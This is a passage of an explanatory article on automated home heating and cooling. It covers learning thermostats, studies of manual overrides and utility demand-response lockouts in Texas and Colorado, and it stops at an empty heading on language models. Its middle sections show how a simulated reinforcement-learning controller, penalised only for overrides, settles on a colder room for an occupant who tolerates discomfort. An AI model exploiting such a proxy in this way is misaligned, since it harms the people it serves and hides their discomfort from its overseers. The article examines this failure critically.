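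The filter divides the energy left in the budget by the time left in the window. Suppose the bedroom would normally use 10 kWh, so the request limits it to 7 kWh. If it has used 5 kWh by 23:00, 2 kWh remain for the last five hours, an average of 0.4 kW. The filter permits somewhat more than this average when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, but reduces the allowance towards the end of the window. If the agent selects 1 kW because the bedroom is getting cold, and the allowance is 10%, the filter reduces the power to 0.44 kW.

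Over a simulated month, the results were:

| Controller | Discomfort | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, ignoring requests | 97.1 Kelvin-hours | 134.6 kWh | 40.75 francs |
| RL, no requests | 75.6 Kelvin-hours | 68.0 kWh | 21.41 francs |
| RL with requests, no filter | 100.6 Kelvin-hours | 63.7 kWh | 18.07 francs |
| RL with requests and filter | 103.6 Kelvin-hours | 69.0 kWh | 19.42 francs |

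The filter added only 3 Kelvin-hours of discomfort. Responding to requests added 25, which raised discomfort by a third compared with the same kind of agent without requests. Jüni and colleagues conclude that their controller is more comfortable than the rules. It was 45.5% more comfortable in a three-day test but slightly less comfortable over the month. The discomfort was mild in absolute terms because they had set the band at an unusually warm 23.5 to 25 °C to make the heating work harder in a sunny room. They suggest that responding to requests may be unsuitable in extreme weather.

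A filter can protect the room instead. *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a layer that checks each heating or cooling action against a range calculated to keep the room within its temperature limits. It calculates that range from the building's steady state, the temperature the room would eventually reach if nothing changed. In the example office, 2 kW of heat eventually holds 21 °C when it is 1 °C outside, but a room starting at 15.6 °C would still be at only 19 °C after 20 hours. A check based on the steady state alone would approve 2 kW on a morning when people are due at eight, even though the room would not reach 21 °C in time.

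A building could run both filters, but someone would have to decide which has priority when the energy budget is used up and the bedroom is cold. The design by Jüni and colleagues gives priority to the grid operator's request.

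## Thermostats that learn from their users' adjustments

In the simulated experiments, someone specified the comfort band in advance as a weight, a budget or a limit. A learning thermostat instead infers the temperatures people want from their adjustments. Households therefore don't have to define comfort in units such as Kelvin-hours, but many uncomfortable people never adjust the thermostat.

### How a Nest builds its schedule

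The best-known example is Google's Nest Learning Thermostat. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* explains that the software at first adds every adjustment to the schedule. Once it has a schedule, which Google's *An introduction to learning* says takes a few days, the software changes it only if the user repeats an adjustment on more than one day. It then looks for a pattern to decide whether to apply the new temperature every day, on weekdays or on one day of the week. If someone starts getting up half an hour earlier and turns up the heating each morning, the scheduled start time moves earlier, but a single adjustment for an evening with guests should not change the schedule.

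Auto-Schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once, which distinguishes it from reinforcement learning (RL). In a thermostat example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the designer supplies a target of 70 °F (21 °C) and the agent learns by trial and error how to reach it. A Nest learns the target and uses ordinary control to reach it. It doesn't experiment with settings, so it won't discover that 19 °C would satisfy an owner who has only chosen 20 and 21.

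The newest model can also add energy-saving temperatures to the schedule based on a phone's location or a motion sensor, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. Someone reading quietly out of the sensor's sight could therefore get a colder room. Owners can let the thermostat make changes automatically, require it to suggest them first, or turn the learning off.

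### The fault of January 2016

In January 2016 some Nest owners woke up in cold houses. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) traces this to a December update that drained the thermostat's battery until it shut down. Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers said the bug had taken about two weeks to appear (The Register, 2016). Sophos (2016) quotes Nick Bilton, a *New York Times* writer who had set his house to 70 °F (21 °C) overnight. His crying baby woke the family at four in the morning, when the baby's room was at 64 °F (18 °C) and the Nest was off.

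Owners had to follow a nine-step procedure to restart the device. Trusted Reviews reported that Nest promised to send an electrician to anyone who couldn't manage it. According to IBTimes UK's *Nest not working*, Nest later said a further update had solved the problem for 99.5% of affected owners, but it did not say how many that was.

None of these reports attributes the failure to the learning. The learned schedule, the ring for overriding it and the switch that calls for heat were all in one device, so they stopped working together. A cheap mechanical thermostat wired in parallel and set to 15 °C would still have started the boiler. This backup would matter most where nobody can restart the heating. Green Building Advisor pointed to second homes, where pipes could freeze, and to older or ill people. Because of the two-week delay, a weekend trial of the update would not have revealed the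 fault.

An office experiment had a better fallback. *Genie* (Balaji, Koh and colleagues, 2016) describes a web-based thermostat that 220 people used over 21 months in a five-floor university building. The wall thermostats kept working, so people could go back to them when Genie went down for a few weekends. But one user, whose thermostat was in a neighbour's locked office, wrote that "genie was my only hope".

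### How often people override

*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) uses data that customers of the thermostat maker ecobee agreed to share with researchers. It draws on 27,764 thermostats and concentrates on 1,410 homes whose owners said they lived alone. These people changed the temperature by hand 0.9 times a day on average. Of these changes, 58% in the cooling season and 57% in the heating season increased energy use, and the rest reduced it. More than half of all the changes replaced a setting that the same person had chosen earlier, so overrides are a poor measure of how well the automation works.

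Half of the 2 °F (1.1 °C) corrections came within about 30 minutes of the previous change in setting, and half of the 8 °F (4.4 °C) corrections came within 15. Kane and Sharma conclude that half of occupants will correct an uncomfortable setting within those times, but their data can't support that because they counted only settings that somebody corrected within two hours. Anyone who put up with a cold room all evening is missing. The size of a correction also measures how far the person changed the setting, not how cold the room was. About a fifth of users made several changes in a row, which Kane and Sharma link to the mistaken belief that a higher setting heats the room faster.

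Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, tested three explanations of when people override their thermostats, using data from 634 thermostats with at least 25 manual changes each. People might act when the temperature leaves their comfort zone, after a fixed delay, or when discomfort has built up over time, much as Kelvin-hours do. The build-up model predicted best on one measure and no better than the others on a second.

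In *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024) started with 701 homes and found about one override every two days. They kept the 119 homes where people were noticeably more likely to turn the heating up when the room was colder. In the other 582, indoor temperature did little to predict when people would adjust the thermostat.

The 119 homes fell into two groups. In 64 "Average" homes, people turned the heating up when it was 21.0 °C indoors on average, and in 55 "Tolerant" homes when it was 19.2 °C. The researchers fitted a curve to each group, giving the probability of an override in the next hour:

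p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·T)))

The probability that someone turns up the heating in a given hour is 1/(1 + e^−(a + bT)), where T is the indoor temperature in °C. On a winter morning or evening, a is 17.8 and b is −1.03 in Average homes, while a is 12.1 and b is −0.82 in Tolerant homes. At 18 °C, the probability is about 32% in an Average home and 7% in a Tolerant one. The chance that nobody turns up the heating during three hours at 18 °C is therefore about three in ten in the Average home and four in five in the Tolerant one.

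A user who overrides the thermostat once every two days gives a learned controller only about 75 examples in a five-month winter, spread over different hours and split between turning the temperature up and turning it down. Brent Huchuk, who studied overrides on ecobee thermostats, said in ASHRAE Journal's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021) that most thermostats offered few examples and that the conditions varied surprisingly from one to the next. Pooling data from many homes doesn't solve this. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data*, which used more than 100,000 thermostats, found that a single model for all homes predicted extremely poorly, while dividing homes into many small groups left too little data in each.

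### Three uses for the same turn of the dial

A controller can treat an override as an immediate command and obey it without learning from it. An ecobee "hold", for example, lasts two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change or until the user cancels it, and then the old schedule resumes.

A controller can also store the override as a **preference label**, a record that this person wanted this temperature at this time. Auto-Schedule and the personal comfort models described earlier do this. These labels can be unreliable because people adjust thermostats for many reasons. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) sent short phone surveys to 20 households in Colorado and Massachusetts, some just after a thermostat change and some at random. Of 220 stated reasons for adjusting thermostats,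 windows, clothing and so on, 118 were about feeling too hot or too cold, and 47% were at least partly about something else. Nineteen involved another person.

Some labels don't come from people. Balaji and colleagues found wall thermostats whose settings jumped repeatedly in the middle of the night, and one that recorded an impossible change of 12 °F. They removed these devices from the analysis by hand, but a thermostat learning on its own would have to exclude such data automatically.

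The third use is as a **penalty in the reward**, so that an RL agent learns to avoid provoking overrides. Liang, Say and colleagues (2025) built a simulated controller of this kind in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*. The agent switches an air conditioner on or off as electricity prices change, and is trained to keep both costs and manual adjustments low. It records recent overrides as +1 for turning the machine on, −1 for turning it off and 0 for no override.

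A separate occupancy reading lets the agent rule out an empty room, but the absence of adjustments can still come from someone who is comfortable, asleep or has given up on the controls. The agent cut costs considerably compared with rule-based control, but its occupant was simulated and objected whenever its program told it to. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (2021) likewise treated a reduction in the time a simulated person spent adjusting the temperature as a success. Fewer adjustments did mean a better match there, because the simulated person reliably corrected a wrong temperature.

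### One degree and three degrees

Suppose Marta and Tom live alone in identical flats that lose heat like the example office, 100 W for every degree of difference between inside and outside. It is 1 °C outside, both are at home all day, and both would like 21 °C. Marta turns up the heating as soon as the room is more than one degree too cold. Tom waits until it is more than three degrees too cold. An agent that minimises energy use plus a penalty for each override settles at the lowest temperature that provokes none:

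| | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature the agent settles on | 20 °C | 18 °C |
| Heat used per day | 45.6 kWh | 40.8 kWh |
| Heat saved compared with 21 °C | 2.4 kWh | 7.2 kWh |
| Kelvin-hours below the wanted temperature | 24 | 72 |
| Overrides | 0 | 0 |

Tom wants exactly the same temperature but has three times the discomfort. In the controller's records, his flat is still the better result, with three times the savings and no complaints.

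Even a tenfold increase in the penalty on overrides would leave his flat at 18 °C, because the occupant makes no overrides at that temperature. Penalizing Kelvin-hours below each occupant's preferred temperature would warm both flats, but the controller would first have to know that he wants 21 °C.

A preference label can supply that. The first time the room drops below 18 °C, Tom turns the dial to 21. A controller that stores the temperature he chose will treat him and Marta alike from then on, while one that stores only the fact of an override loses that temperature. Storing the chosen temperature works if people go straight to the one they want, and many may not. The average change in the Quebec homes was only about half a degree. If Tom turns the dial from 18 to 18.5 °C, the label will be 2.5 degrees below the temperature he wants.

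### Why people stay silent

Some people can't reach the controls or doubt that they work. The building in the Genie study had 236 heating and cooling zones with one thermostat each, and a zone could contain several offices. In 81% of the 152 office zones studied, people made fewer than five adjustments a month, yet they rated their comfort with the wall thermostats at only 2.9 out of 5. One occupant was cold and didn't know where the thermostat was, and another thought it had never done anything. Some ran space heaters in summer, and one taped a folder to the ceiling to block the cold air.

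Comfort ratings rose to 4.2 with Genie, which let people move the setpoint by 3 °F (1.7 °C) either way, while the wall thermostats nominally allowed 1 °F. Zones with Genie used 3.4% more energy than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The comfort ratings come from only 32 survey replies, mostly from computer scientists who had chosen to use the system, but the low ratings before Genie suggest that office workers can be uncomfortable even when they rarely adjust the thermostat.

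People may also leave a thermostat alone out of habit. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examined nine years of data from 1,263 Californian homes with ecobee thermostats. In 63.4% of them, people kept the factory's three schedules and appear never to have revisited the settings after installation. Setpoints in these homes didn't change even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home all day. A controller that treated this lack of changes as approval would learn the manufacturer's defaults.

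Cost also stops some people from adjusting the thermostat, and surveys of overrides tend to miss this. Only one of the 220 reasons collected by Pathak and colleagues mentioned money, but the researchers asked people to explain actions they had taken, and someone who leaves the heating low to save money has no action to explain. The "Tolerant" homes in Quebec may include some of these people, since thermostat data can't separate a preference for cool rooms from worry about the bill.

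A lack of overrides is better evidence that people accept a setting when they know what they are getting in return. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2023) randomly encouraged households to turn on a feature that reduces air conditioning in the most expensive afternoon hours. The feature raised the temperature above what people preferred, mainly in homes where someone was usually in during the day, but households seldom overrode it. Blonz and colleagues infer that households accept a little discomfort for lower bills. That is reasonable, since the households had agreed to the feature and it saved them money, but the person at home on a hot afternoon may not be the one who pays the bill or turned the feature on.

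Illness and age make overrides an even weaker signal of what users need. Someone in bed with flu may not get up to change the setting, and older people may not feel the cold, so penalizing the controller for overrides does little for either. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies, lists the gap between the conditions sensors measure and those people experience as one of four unresolved tensions in home heating. It warns that automated control based on wrongly inferred preferences can be difficult to correct.

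### Thermostats connected to nothing

Some office thermostats do nothing. When the trade paper ACHR News (2003) asked on its website whether readers had installed dummy thermostats, 51 of the 70 who replied said yes. Readers with a story to tell were more likely to answer, so the survey confirms that the practice exists but is a poor measure of how common it is. In The Vindicator's *Who controls the temperature in your office?*, building engineer Gary McBee also said he had installed them for their psychological benefit.

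One installer said he had lost two compressors because visitors kept turning a thermostat down to 50 °F, and that he lost none the summer after he disconnected it. Another put a dummy beside the real thermostat, gave the floor manager the key, and reported that service calls stopped.

Feeling in control affects how satisfied people are with a room, so some of those occupants may really have felt better. But the calls would also stop if they had run out of things to try. Dan Int-Hout, a former chair of the committee behind ASHRAE's comfort standard, accepted dummy thermostats for some chronic complainers but warned that people eventually find out. He also said the dummies can hide a fault in which badly distributed air leaves the floor cold while the thermostat reads normally. A controller trained on that building's complaints would wrongly learn that conditions were fine.

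### Several people, one setting

When two people share a thermostat, an override shows only what one of them wanted. In a shared office in the building that used Genie, two people with different preferences changed the setting several times a day. Genie's designers listed the rooms in each zone on the screen, asked people to be considerate and left them to sort out conflicts in person.

*Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) models a room where each person carries a remote control and signals when the temperature leaves a personal tolerance range. Its four users have these preferences:

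| User | Ideal | Tolerance either side | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 °C | 2 | 15 to 19 °C |
| 2 | 18 °C | 2 | 16 to 20 °C |
| 3 | 19.5 °C | 3 | 16.5 to 22.5 °C |
| 4 | 20 °C | 1.5 | 18.5 to 21.5 °C |

Nobody signals between 18.5 and 19 °C, so a controller designed to save heat as well would choose 18.5 °C. If user 4 tolerated a difference of 3 °C instead of 1.5 °C, nobody would signal between 17 and 19 °C, and the same controller would choose 17 °C, which is 3 °C below what user 4 likes. Being more tolerant would therefore leave user 4 another 1.5 °C away from their preferred temperature, just as being easy-going left Tom further from his.

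Kane and Sharma found that overrides happened as quickly across all the homes in their data as in single-person homes, and concluded that social factors matter little. But their method can detect only disputes that lead someone to adjust the thermostat, so it misses a person who puts on a jumper to avoid an argument.

### Asking, fixed limits and expiry

The most direct remedy is to ask occupants whether they are comfortable. The US government tested this in a Phoenix courthouse and federal building, where workers could tap "too hot", "too cold" or "comfortable" in an app. *Socially Driven HVAC Optimization* (Howett, Rizy and Wolfe, 2015) reports that a complaint brought a burst of warm or cool air, after which the system gradually returned to its energy-saving settings. The temperature range widened from 70–75 °F (21–24 °C) to 68–77 °F (20–25 °C). In a survey, 83% of occupants said they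 were more comfortable than before. Calls to maintenance about the temperature fell by 59%, probably in part because people could use the app instead.

Howett and colleagues suggest that the range is wider either because people will accept a two-degree shift from whatever they are used to or because 68–77 °F is comfortable in its own right. If the system relaxes its settings until somebody taps, the final range may instead measure how much discomfort people will tolerate before reaching for their phones. The survey is better evidence here because it reached people who hadn't tapped.

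For the same reason, a learning thermostat should sometimes survey its users at random moments. The surveys by Pathak and colleagues took under ten seconds and came at most eight times a week, and a few of them would soon have shown that Tom was sitting at 18 °C. None came between ten at night and seven in the morning, so they would have missed the cold nights that residents reported in Indiana.

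Fixed limits protect people who don't answer. A health floor of 18 °C would not help Tom, who is already at that temperature. A tighter rule would stop the software from going more than one degree below the last temperature a person chose unless that person agreed. That would put Tom at 20 °C, the same as Marta. Google's suggestion mode offers similar protection if people read the notifications.

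Expiry deals with the opposite problem, an override that stays on after it is needed. People who use the "hold" function tend to consume more energy because they forget to cancel it, according to the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describing research by Alizamir and colleagues. But an override that expires too soon is a nuisance. The wall thermostats in Genie's building ran the system for only two hours at a time on weekends, so one regular weekend worker had to keep pressing the button. Genie allowed up to 14 hours.

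Ending an override automatically can also do harm if the room returns to a bad schedule. Suppose an 82-year-old turns the heating up to 21 °C at ten in the evening, and at midnight the override ends and the thermostat returns to the scheduled 17 °C. She is asleep by the time the room gets cold, so she can't renew the override. An override that raises the heating should therefore last until morning, or end at a temperature that is safe for the person in the room.

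## Texas 2021 and Colorado 2022: utilities that change home thermostats

Remote, rule-based programmes made the thermostat changes that angered people in Texas in June 2021 and in Colorado in August 2022. When a company decided to cut electricity demand, software raised the temperature setting in enrolled homes by a few degrees. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a learned model was involved, but the two cases are the best documented tests of consent and override. A utility using a learned controller would need the same permission from the same households, and people who felt too hot would still try to turn the temperature down.

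### Why utilities turn thermostats up

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. A mismatch can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts, according to *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature (O'Connor, 2026). When supply falls short, a utility can use rolling blackouts, cutting off one area after another for short periods to keep the whole system from failing. Demand response is the milder alternative, which uses higher prices or payments to persuade customers to use less electricity at critical times.

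Utilities target air conditioners on hot afternoons because a central unit draws about 3 kW. From the 1970s, they fitted switches that turned air conditioners off for part of each hour. Internet-connected thermostats let them raise the temperature setting instead. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty evaluated such a programme at Sacramento's community-owned utility in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*. Over three summers, the average participating home drew 2.29 kW during an event, 0.74 kW less than the 3.03 kW it would otherwise have drawn.

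Savings shrink during an event because air conditioners stop at first but restart when the house reaches the higher setting, and some people get too hot and cancel. In Sacramento's four-hour events of 2024, the average home saved 1.32 kW in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst.

**Pre-cooling** is meant to slow that fade by cooling the house before the event, so it takes longer to warm up. BGE, Baltimore's electricity company, may move thermostats by up to 3 °F beforehand and up to 4 °F during the event, according to its *Adjustment Events*. Suppose it is 35 °C outside, a room like the example office is at 24 °C, and sun and people add 1 kW of heat. With the air conditioner off, the room takes about two and a quarter hours to warm by 4 °F (2.2 °C). If the air conditioner first cools it by 3 °F, to 22.3 °C, reaching the same temperature takes about three and three-quarter hours, nearly the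 whole of a four-hour event. However, pre-cooling uses extra electricity beforehand and widens the temperature swing from 2.2 °C to 3.9 °C.

Evaluations of California programmes had repeatedly claimed that pre-cooling homes before an event, when the utility raises thermostat settings, keeps people comfortable and makes them less likely to cancel. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues tested this in California in *Beyond Automation* by alternating event days with and without pre-cooling. On pre-cooled days, though, fewer thermostats stayed in the event to the end and slightly more people cancelled. Participants told interviewers that they noticed the warmth more after a cool start. The project covered only 63 households, so the difference could be chance.

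### Texas: a test event and a sweepstakes

In June 2021, ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, asked residents to set their thermostats to 78 °F (25.6 °C). Gizmodo's *Texas Power Companies Are Remotely Raising Temperatures on Residents’ Smart Thermostats* reports that CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility, ran a test event from 2 to 5 p.m. on 16 June. CenterPoint notified EnergyHub, which controls thermostats for more than 50 utilities, and EnergyHub then raised thermostat settings by up to 4 °F for households in the Smart Savers Texas programme.

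Brandon English came home from work that Wednesday to find his wife and three-month-old daughter had woken from a nap sweating, in a house that had reached 78 °F. He left the programme as soon as he found out about it. That temperature is unlikely to harm a healthy adult, but it is well above what British advice recommends for a sleeping baby's room.

Mulder (2021) reports in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs* that the family's thermostat came with a home security package. Participants joined through the app for the thermostat or the security system, and each event entered them in a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills. Erika Diamond of EnergyHub said applicants saw the terms, signed them digitally and received emails about their application. It is unclear why this family didn't know.

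The television host Tucker Carlson said that power companies had raised thermostats without people's permission. Mulder, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated this false because the customers had agreed. Chuck DeVore of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, accepted that they had, but argued that few people read the small print. Mulder is right that customers gave permission, but DeVore is right that this is little evidence they knew what they had agreed to. Paying customers through a prize draw probably made the problem worse, because a household that never wins has no reminder that it joined, whereas a yearly bill credit provides one.

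EnergyHub said that participants could opt out of any event at any time, but a year later some users reported that they had been unable to override their thermostats. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Is your electric company remotely adjusting your thermostat?* describes a Nest owner who said on TikTok that he couldn't lower the temperature even after the event had ended. A commenter on Reddit recalled that during the winter freeze of 2021, the thermostat went back to 58 to 60 °F (14 to 16 °C) after every attempt to warm the house.

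Nobody appears to have checked these accounts against the thermostats' records. The winter account probably concerns another programme or setting, since the Smart Savers events ran only from June to September. But a spokesperson for TXU, a Texas electricity retailer, told the newspaper that customers could "typically" override an event, a weaker assurance than EnergyHub's.

### Colorado: 22,000 locked thermostats

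On Tuesday 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C), Xcel Energy customers found a message on their thermostats saying that an "energy emergency" had locked the temperature. The company confirmed the lock. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the lock affected 22,000 members of a programme called AC Rewards and lasted for hours. Tony Talarico, who was trying to cool his partner's house, said the thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88 °F (31 °C).

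The 2022 event in Colorado was the first in the six years of Xcel's programme that members could not override. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. He said that the programme was voluntary, that members received $100 for joining and $25 a year, and that they had agreed to give up some control. He called the result "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but very helpful to everyone else.

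The terms allowed this. Boston 25 News reported that customers could opt out except in rare system emergencies. Xcel had used similar wording for years. In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked why a customer who could opt out should get a rebate. Madden (2019), in *Data Request No. 1-22*, answered for Xcel by quoting its Minnesota terms, which let customers opt out of "most" events. Those terms also let the company change the terms for customers who opted out often, or remove those customers from the program.

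The lock alone doesn't explain the reports of 88 °F, because an air conditioner set to 79 °F should start as soon as the room passes that temperature. A house at 88 °F probably had equipment too weak for that day's heat, a fault, or a setting that was already high before the programme raised it. Unlocking the thermostat would have helped only in the last case.

Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, which suggested checking indoor temperatures during events and considering a temperature threshold. In April 2022, four months before it locked customers' thermostats, Xcel promised to analyse the matter that year.

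Some customers didn't know that the lock existed. Denver7 reported in a follow-up that when Lisa Bledsoe's house in Greeley reached 80 °F that afternoon, she thought the air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a repair visit, about four times the annual payment. The technician found nothing wrong.

### How many people refuse, and what that costs

The strongest practical argument for a lock is that overrides reduce the programme's savings on the day they matter. Bourg and colleagues cite research that found a 14.8% opt-out rate in California in the 2019 season, which cut the total saving by the same percentage. In Guidehouse's 2020 surveys of Xcel's Colorado members, 20% said they had opted out of an event. The share was 44% among those who knew that an event was happening.

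Those two Colorado figures imply that fewer than half of the members had noticed the event, so override rates are low partly because some people don't know an event is happening. Memory is also unreliable, since nearly half of the people Guidehouse surveyed on a day without an event reported a change in comfort. Official override rates may also be too low because utilities routinely remove customers who opt out often.

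If the Colorado homes saved as much as the Sacramento ones, 22,000 of them would have cut demand by about 16 MW with ordinary overrides. If those overrides reduced the possible saving by 14.8%, Xcel's lock would have saved nearly 3 MW more by preventing them, enough to supply about 900 homes on such an afternoon. It would also have stopped roughly 3,300 households from cancelling when they wanted to.

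That is about three and a half households kept warmer than they wanted for each home's worth of power saved. The ratio stays the same if 44% would have cancelled, because both numbers grow together. By the fourth hour, with savings as low as Sacramento's, it would be nearer eight to one. Many people would accept the first ratio to avoid a blackout, which would leave homes without cooling, lights or medical equipment. The ratio gets steadily worse with time, which is a good reason to keep any lock short.

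On 11 August 2025, equipment at a substation near Baltimore began arcing. According to PJM (2025), which operates the regional grid, cutting about 20 MW prevented a possible cascade of 1,200 MW. Apparently in the same emergency, BGE asked customers to save power because a power plant had suddenly disconnected. The BayNet's *BGE Warns Of Possible Blackouts After Power Plant Disconnection* reports that BGE also switched enrolled air conditioners off for part or all of the time, and that customers could not override this. The event supports having an emergency tool, but PJM described a local transmission problem, so a statewide lock would impose the same discomfort on homes whose savings could not relieve the overloaded lines.

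### Consent that people forget

Defenders of thermostat locks can argue that members signed the terms, were paid and could have left. But the terms vary a lot between programmes, so a customer who had heard of one could easily misjudge another.

| Programme | Payment | What it may do | Can the occupant refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Savers Texas, 2022 | draw for $5,000 at each event | up to 4 °F warmer for one to four hours | at any time, according to EnergyHub |
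| CPS Energy, San Antonio, 2022 | $85, then $30 a year | a few degrees, usually for two hours | at any time |
| AC Rewards, Colorado, 2020–22 | $100, then $25 a year | 4 °F warmer for four or six hours | except in emergencies |
| Sacramento, 2022–25 | up to $50, then $25 a year or special prices | warmer for up to four hours | at any time |
| PeakRewards, Baltimore, 2026 | bill credits | air conditioner cycled on and off at 50% | two ordinary event days, no emergencies |

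Signing up for a utility's program is weak evidence that a customer expects to be locked out of the thermostat. AC Rewards members had been able to override every event for six years, and Talarico said he had no idea that this could change. Guidehouse had found that some new members weren't sure they had enrolled, and that most expected an email or app message before each event. Xcel sent no emails about events and gave advance notice only through the thermostat's app.

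The people in a house may also not be the ones who signed up. The Colorado thermostat that Talarico couldn't change was in his partner's home, and the Texas household included a baby. In Baltimore, someone who moves into a house that already has a PeakRewards device joins automatically, according to BGE. This is consent only in a loose sense, even if the newcomer gets the credits and can ask for changes later.

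A company can withhold payment from people who always cancel without locking their thermostats, though South Dakota's regulator had a point that paying them achieves nothing. Some Sacramento customers chose a tariff that added 50 cents per kWh during events and took 2 cents off at other times in summer. Running a 3 kW air conditioner for an hour of an event cost them an extra $1.50, but they were free to do it. They saved 0.98 kW on average, a third more than the other participants. The utility had mostly recruited people whose usage already suited the tariff, so the price may not explain the whole difference. The tariff also cost the utility more per customer.

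### A way out for the person who needs one

The objection to locking thermostats is strongest for infants, ill people and older people. On a dry afternoon, 79 °F is mild for most adults, but it may not be for someone with a weak heart or a fever. As the review of health limits showed, nobody has established a safe indoor maximum. The company can't tell who is in the house. Neither the Texas nor the Colorado reports describe an injury, but a rare danger might not show up in a few hours with 22,000 thermostats locked.

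An override doesn't help someone who doesn't notice the heat or can't reach the thermostat, so a programme also needs an indoor temperature at which the software automatically ends the utility's adjustment. Smart thermostats already measure indoor temperature. If the limit were 82 °F, a house that had started with a high setting would get its cooling back. In a house where the air conditioner was already running at full capacity, the same reading could trigger a call or a message to a relative.

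Utilities fear that if customers could override their thermostats during an energy emergency, everyone would. Based on the figures above, if 15% did, a company could make up the loss by enrolling about 17% more homes, or 3,800 for AC Rewards. At $100 each, that comes to about $380,000, plus $95,000 a year, compared with the $9.5 million that Xcel had budgeted for residential demand response rebates in 2022. The company would have to recruit those homes before an emergency, so the argument for locking thermostats is weaker when it has had six years to plan.

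### What changed afterwards

Xcel seems to have changed little since the lockout. Its *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new AC Rewards members that year and does not mention the lockout in its paragraph on the programme. Colorado's regulator does not appear to have issued an order about the lockout. In a press release of 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) again asked customers to conserve, this time from 3 p.m. to 10 p.m. The company has since projected a shortage of generating capacity, and O'Connor writes that it plans to use demand response to help cover the shortage.

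If anything, Xcel Energy's promise to customers has become less accurate. In August 2026, its enrolment page told them they could "opt out of any event, any time". That same month, KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) reported that AC Rewards had blocked a Colorado woman from setting her thermostat below 79 °F while the grid was under stress. A company that reserves the right to lock thermostats should disclose this beside the $100 offer.

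During the 2025 emergency, some air conditioners in BGE's Baltimore programme could be off for the entire event because their owners had chosen 100% cycling. Since 1 May 2026, BGE has set all members to 50% cycling. They still can't leave an emergency event, which BGE warns could last ten hours or longer. Halving the cooling for that long on a very hot day can leave a house much warmer than a fixed setting of 79 °F would, because a cycling switch has no target temperature.

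California took the opposite view and wrote the override into its building code. The California Energy Commission's *Joint Appendix JA5* (2022) sets out what a thermostat must do to gain certification for demand response:

- The occupant can change the setting at any time, including during an event, and can change or remove the automatic response altogether.
- The default response is 4 °F warmer in summer and 4 °F cooler in winter. An alternative default uses fixed settings of 82 °F (27.8 °C) and 60 °F (15.6 °C).
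- By default, nobody can set it remotely above 90 °F (32.2 °C) or below 50 °F (10 °C).
- The display shows that an event is in progress.

After the event, the thermostat returns to the programmed setting or to the one the occupant had chosen beforehand. Bledsoe would have benefited from the display rule, and Talarico from the override. The remote limits are much less protective, because 90 °F is above the 87 °F at which California requires employers to reduce workers' exposure to heat, and 50 °F is far below the usual health minimum. The occupant's ability to override provides nearly all the protection, so the specification does little for someone who can't use the thermostat.

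The rule also applies to the device, so it protects a household only if the thermostat is certified. On other thermostats, one option in the manufacturer's software can be enough to block overrides. Bourg and colleagues found such an option in one of the two brands they used, although the researchers left it off.

### Letting data choose the homes and hours

It is hard to find publicly documented programmes that let a learned model decide when to call an event or how far to raise each thermostat. Jüni and colleagues trained an agent to meet grid requests, but it ran only in simulation. Thermostat manufacturers use their own algorithms to limit discomfort during Sacramento's events, but Liddell and colleagues don't describe how these work.

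The closest documented example is a trial in Sacramento in August 2025. The utility wanted steady savings throughout the event because California's rules for reserve capacity count only the weakest hour. It sorted homes by how much they had saved in each hour of earlier events. Homes that had saved power for two hours and then stopped joined a two-hour group, while homes that had saved in every hour stayed eligible for the full event. Sorting homes on past data is very different from reinforcement learning. In the method's one trial, the sorted homes and the homes called in the ordinary way both saved 0.50 kW in the weakest hour, but the sorted homes saved less on average, 0.61 kW compared with 0.80 kW. The comparison is weak because the utility expected the two groups to behave differently.

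More precise control can also lead people to refuse more often. In spring 2025, Bourg and colleagues adjusted thermostats every hour in proportion to the price of electricity, and participants received up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat followed all the signals on any test day. The researchers blame the notifications, and had to leave that season out of their savings estimates.

A model that learns from past savings will tend to choose households that stay in events to the end. As with learning thermostats, the fact that people don't override the settings doesn't prove that they are comfortable. Sacramento's method already gives the longest events to the homes that cancelled least. Together with the practice of removing people who often opt out, this could concentrate the discomfort on the same households every summer. Limiting the hours each home contributes in a season would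 prevent this, and so would asking a few of those households how hot it got.

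## Language models as building operators

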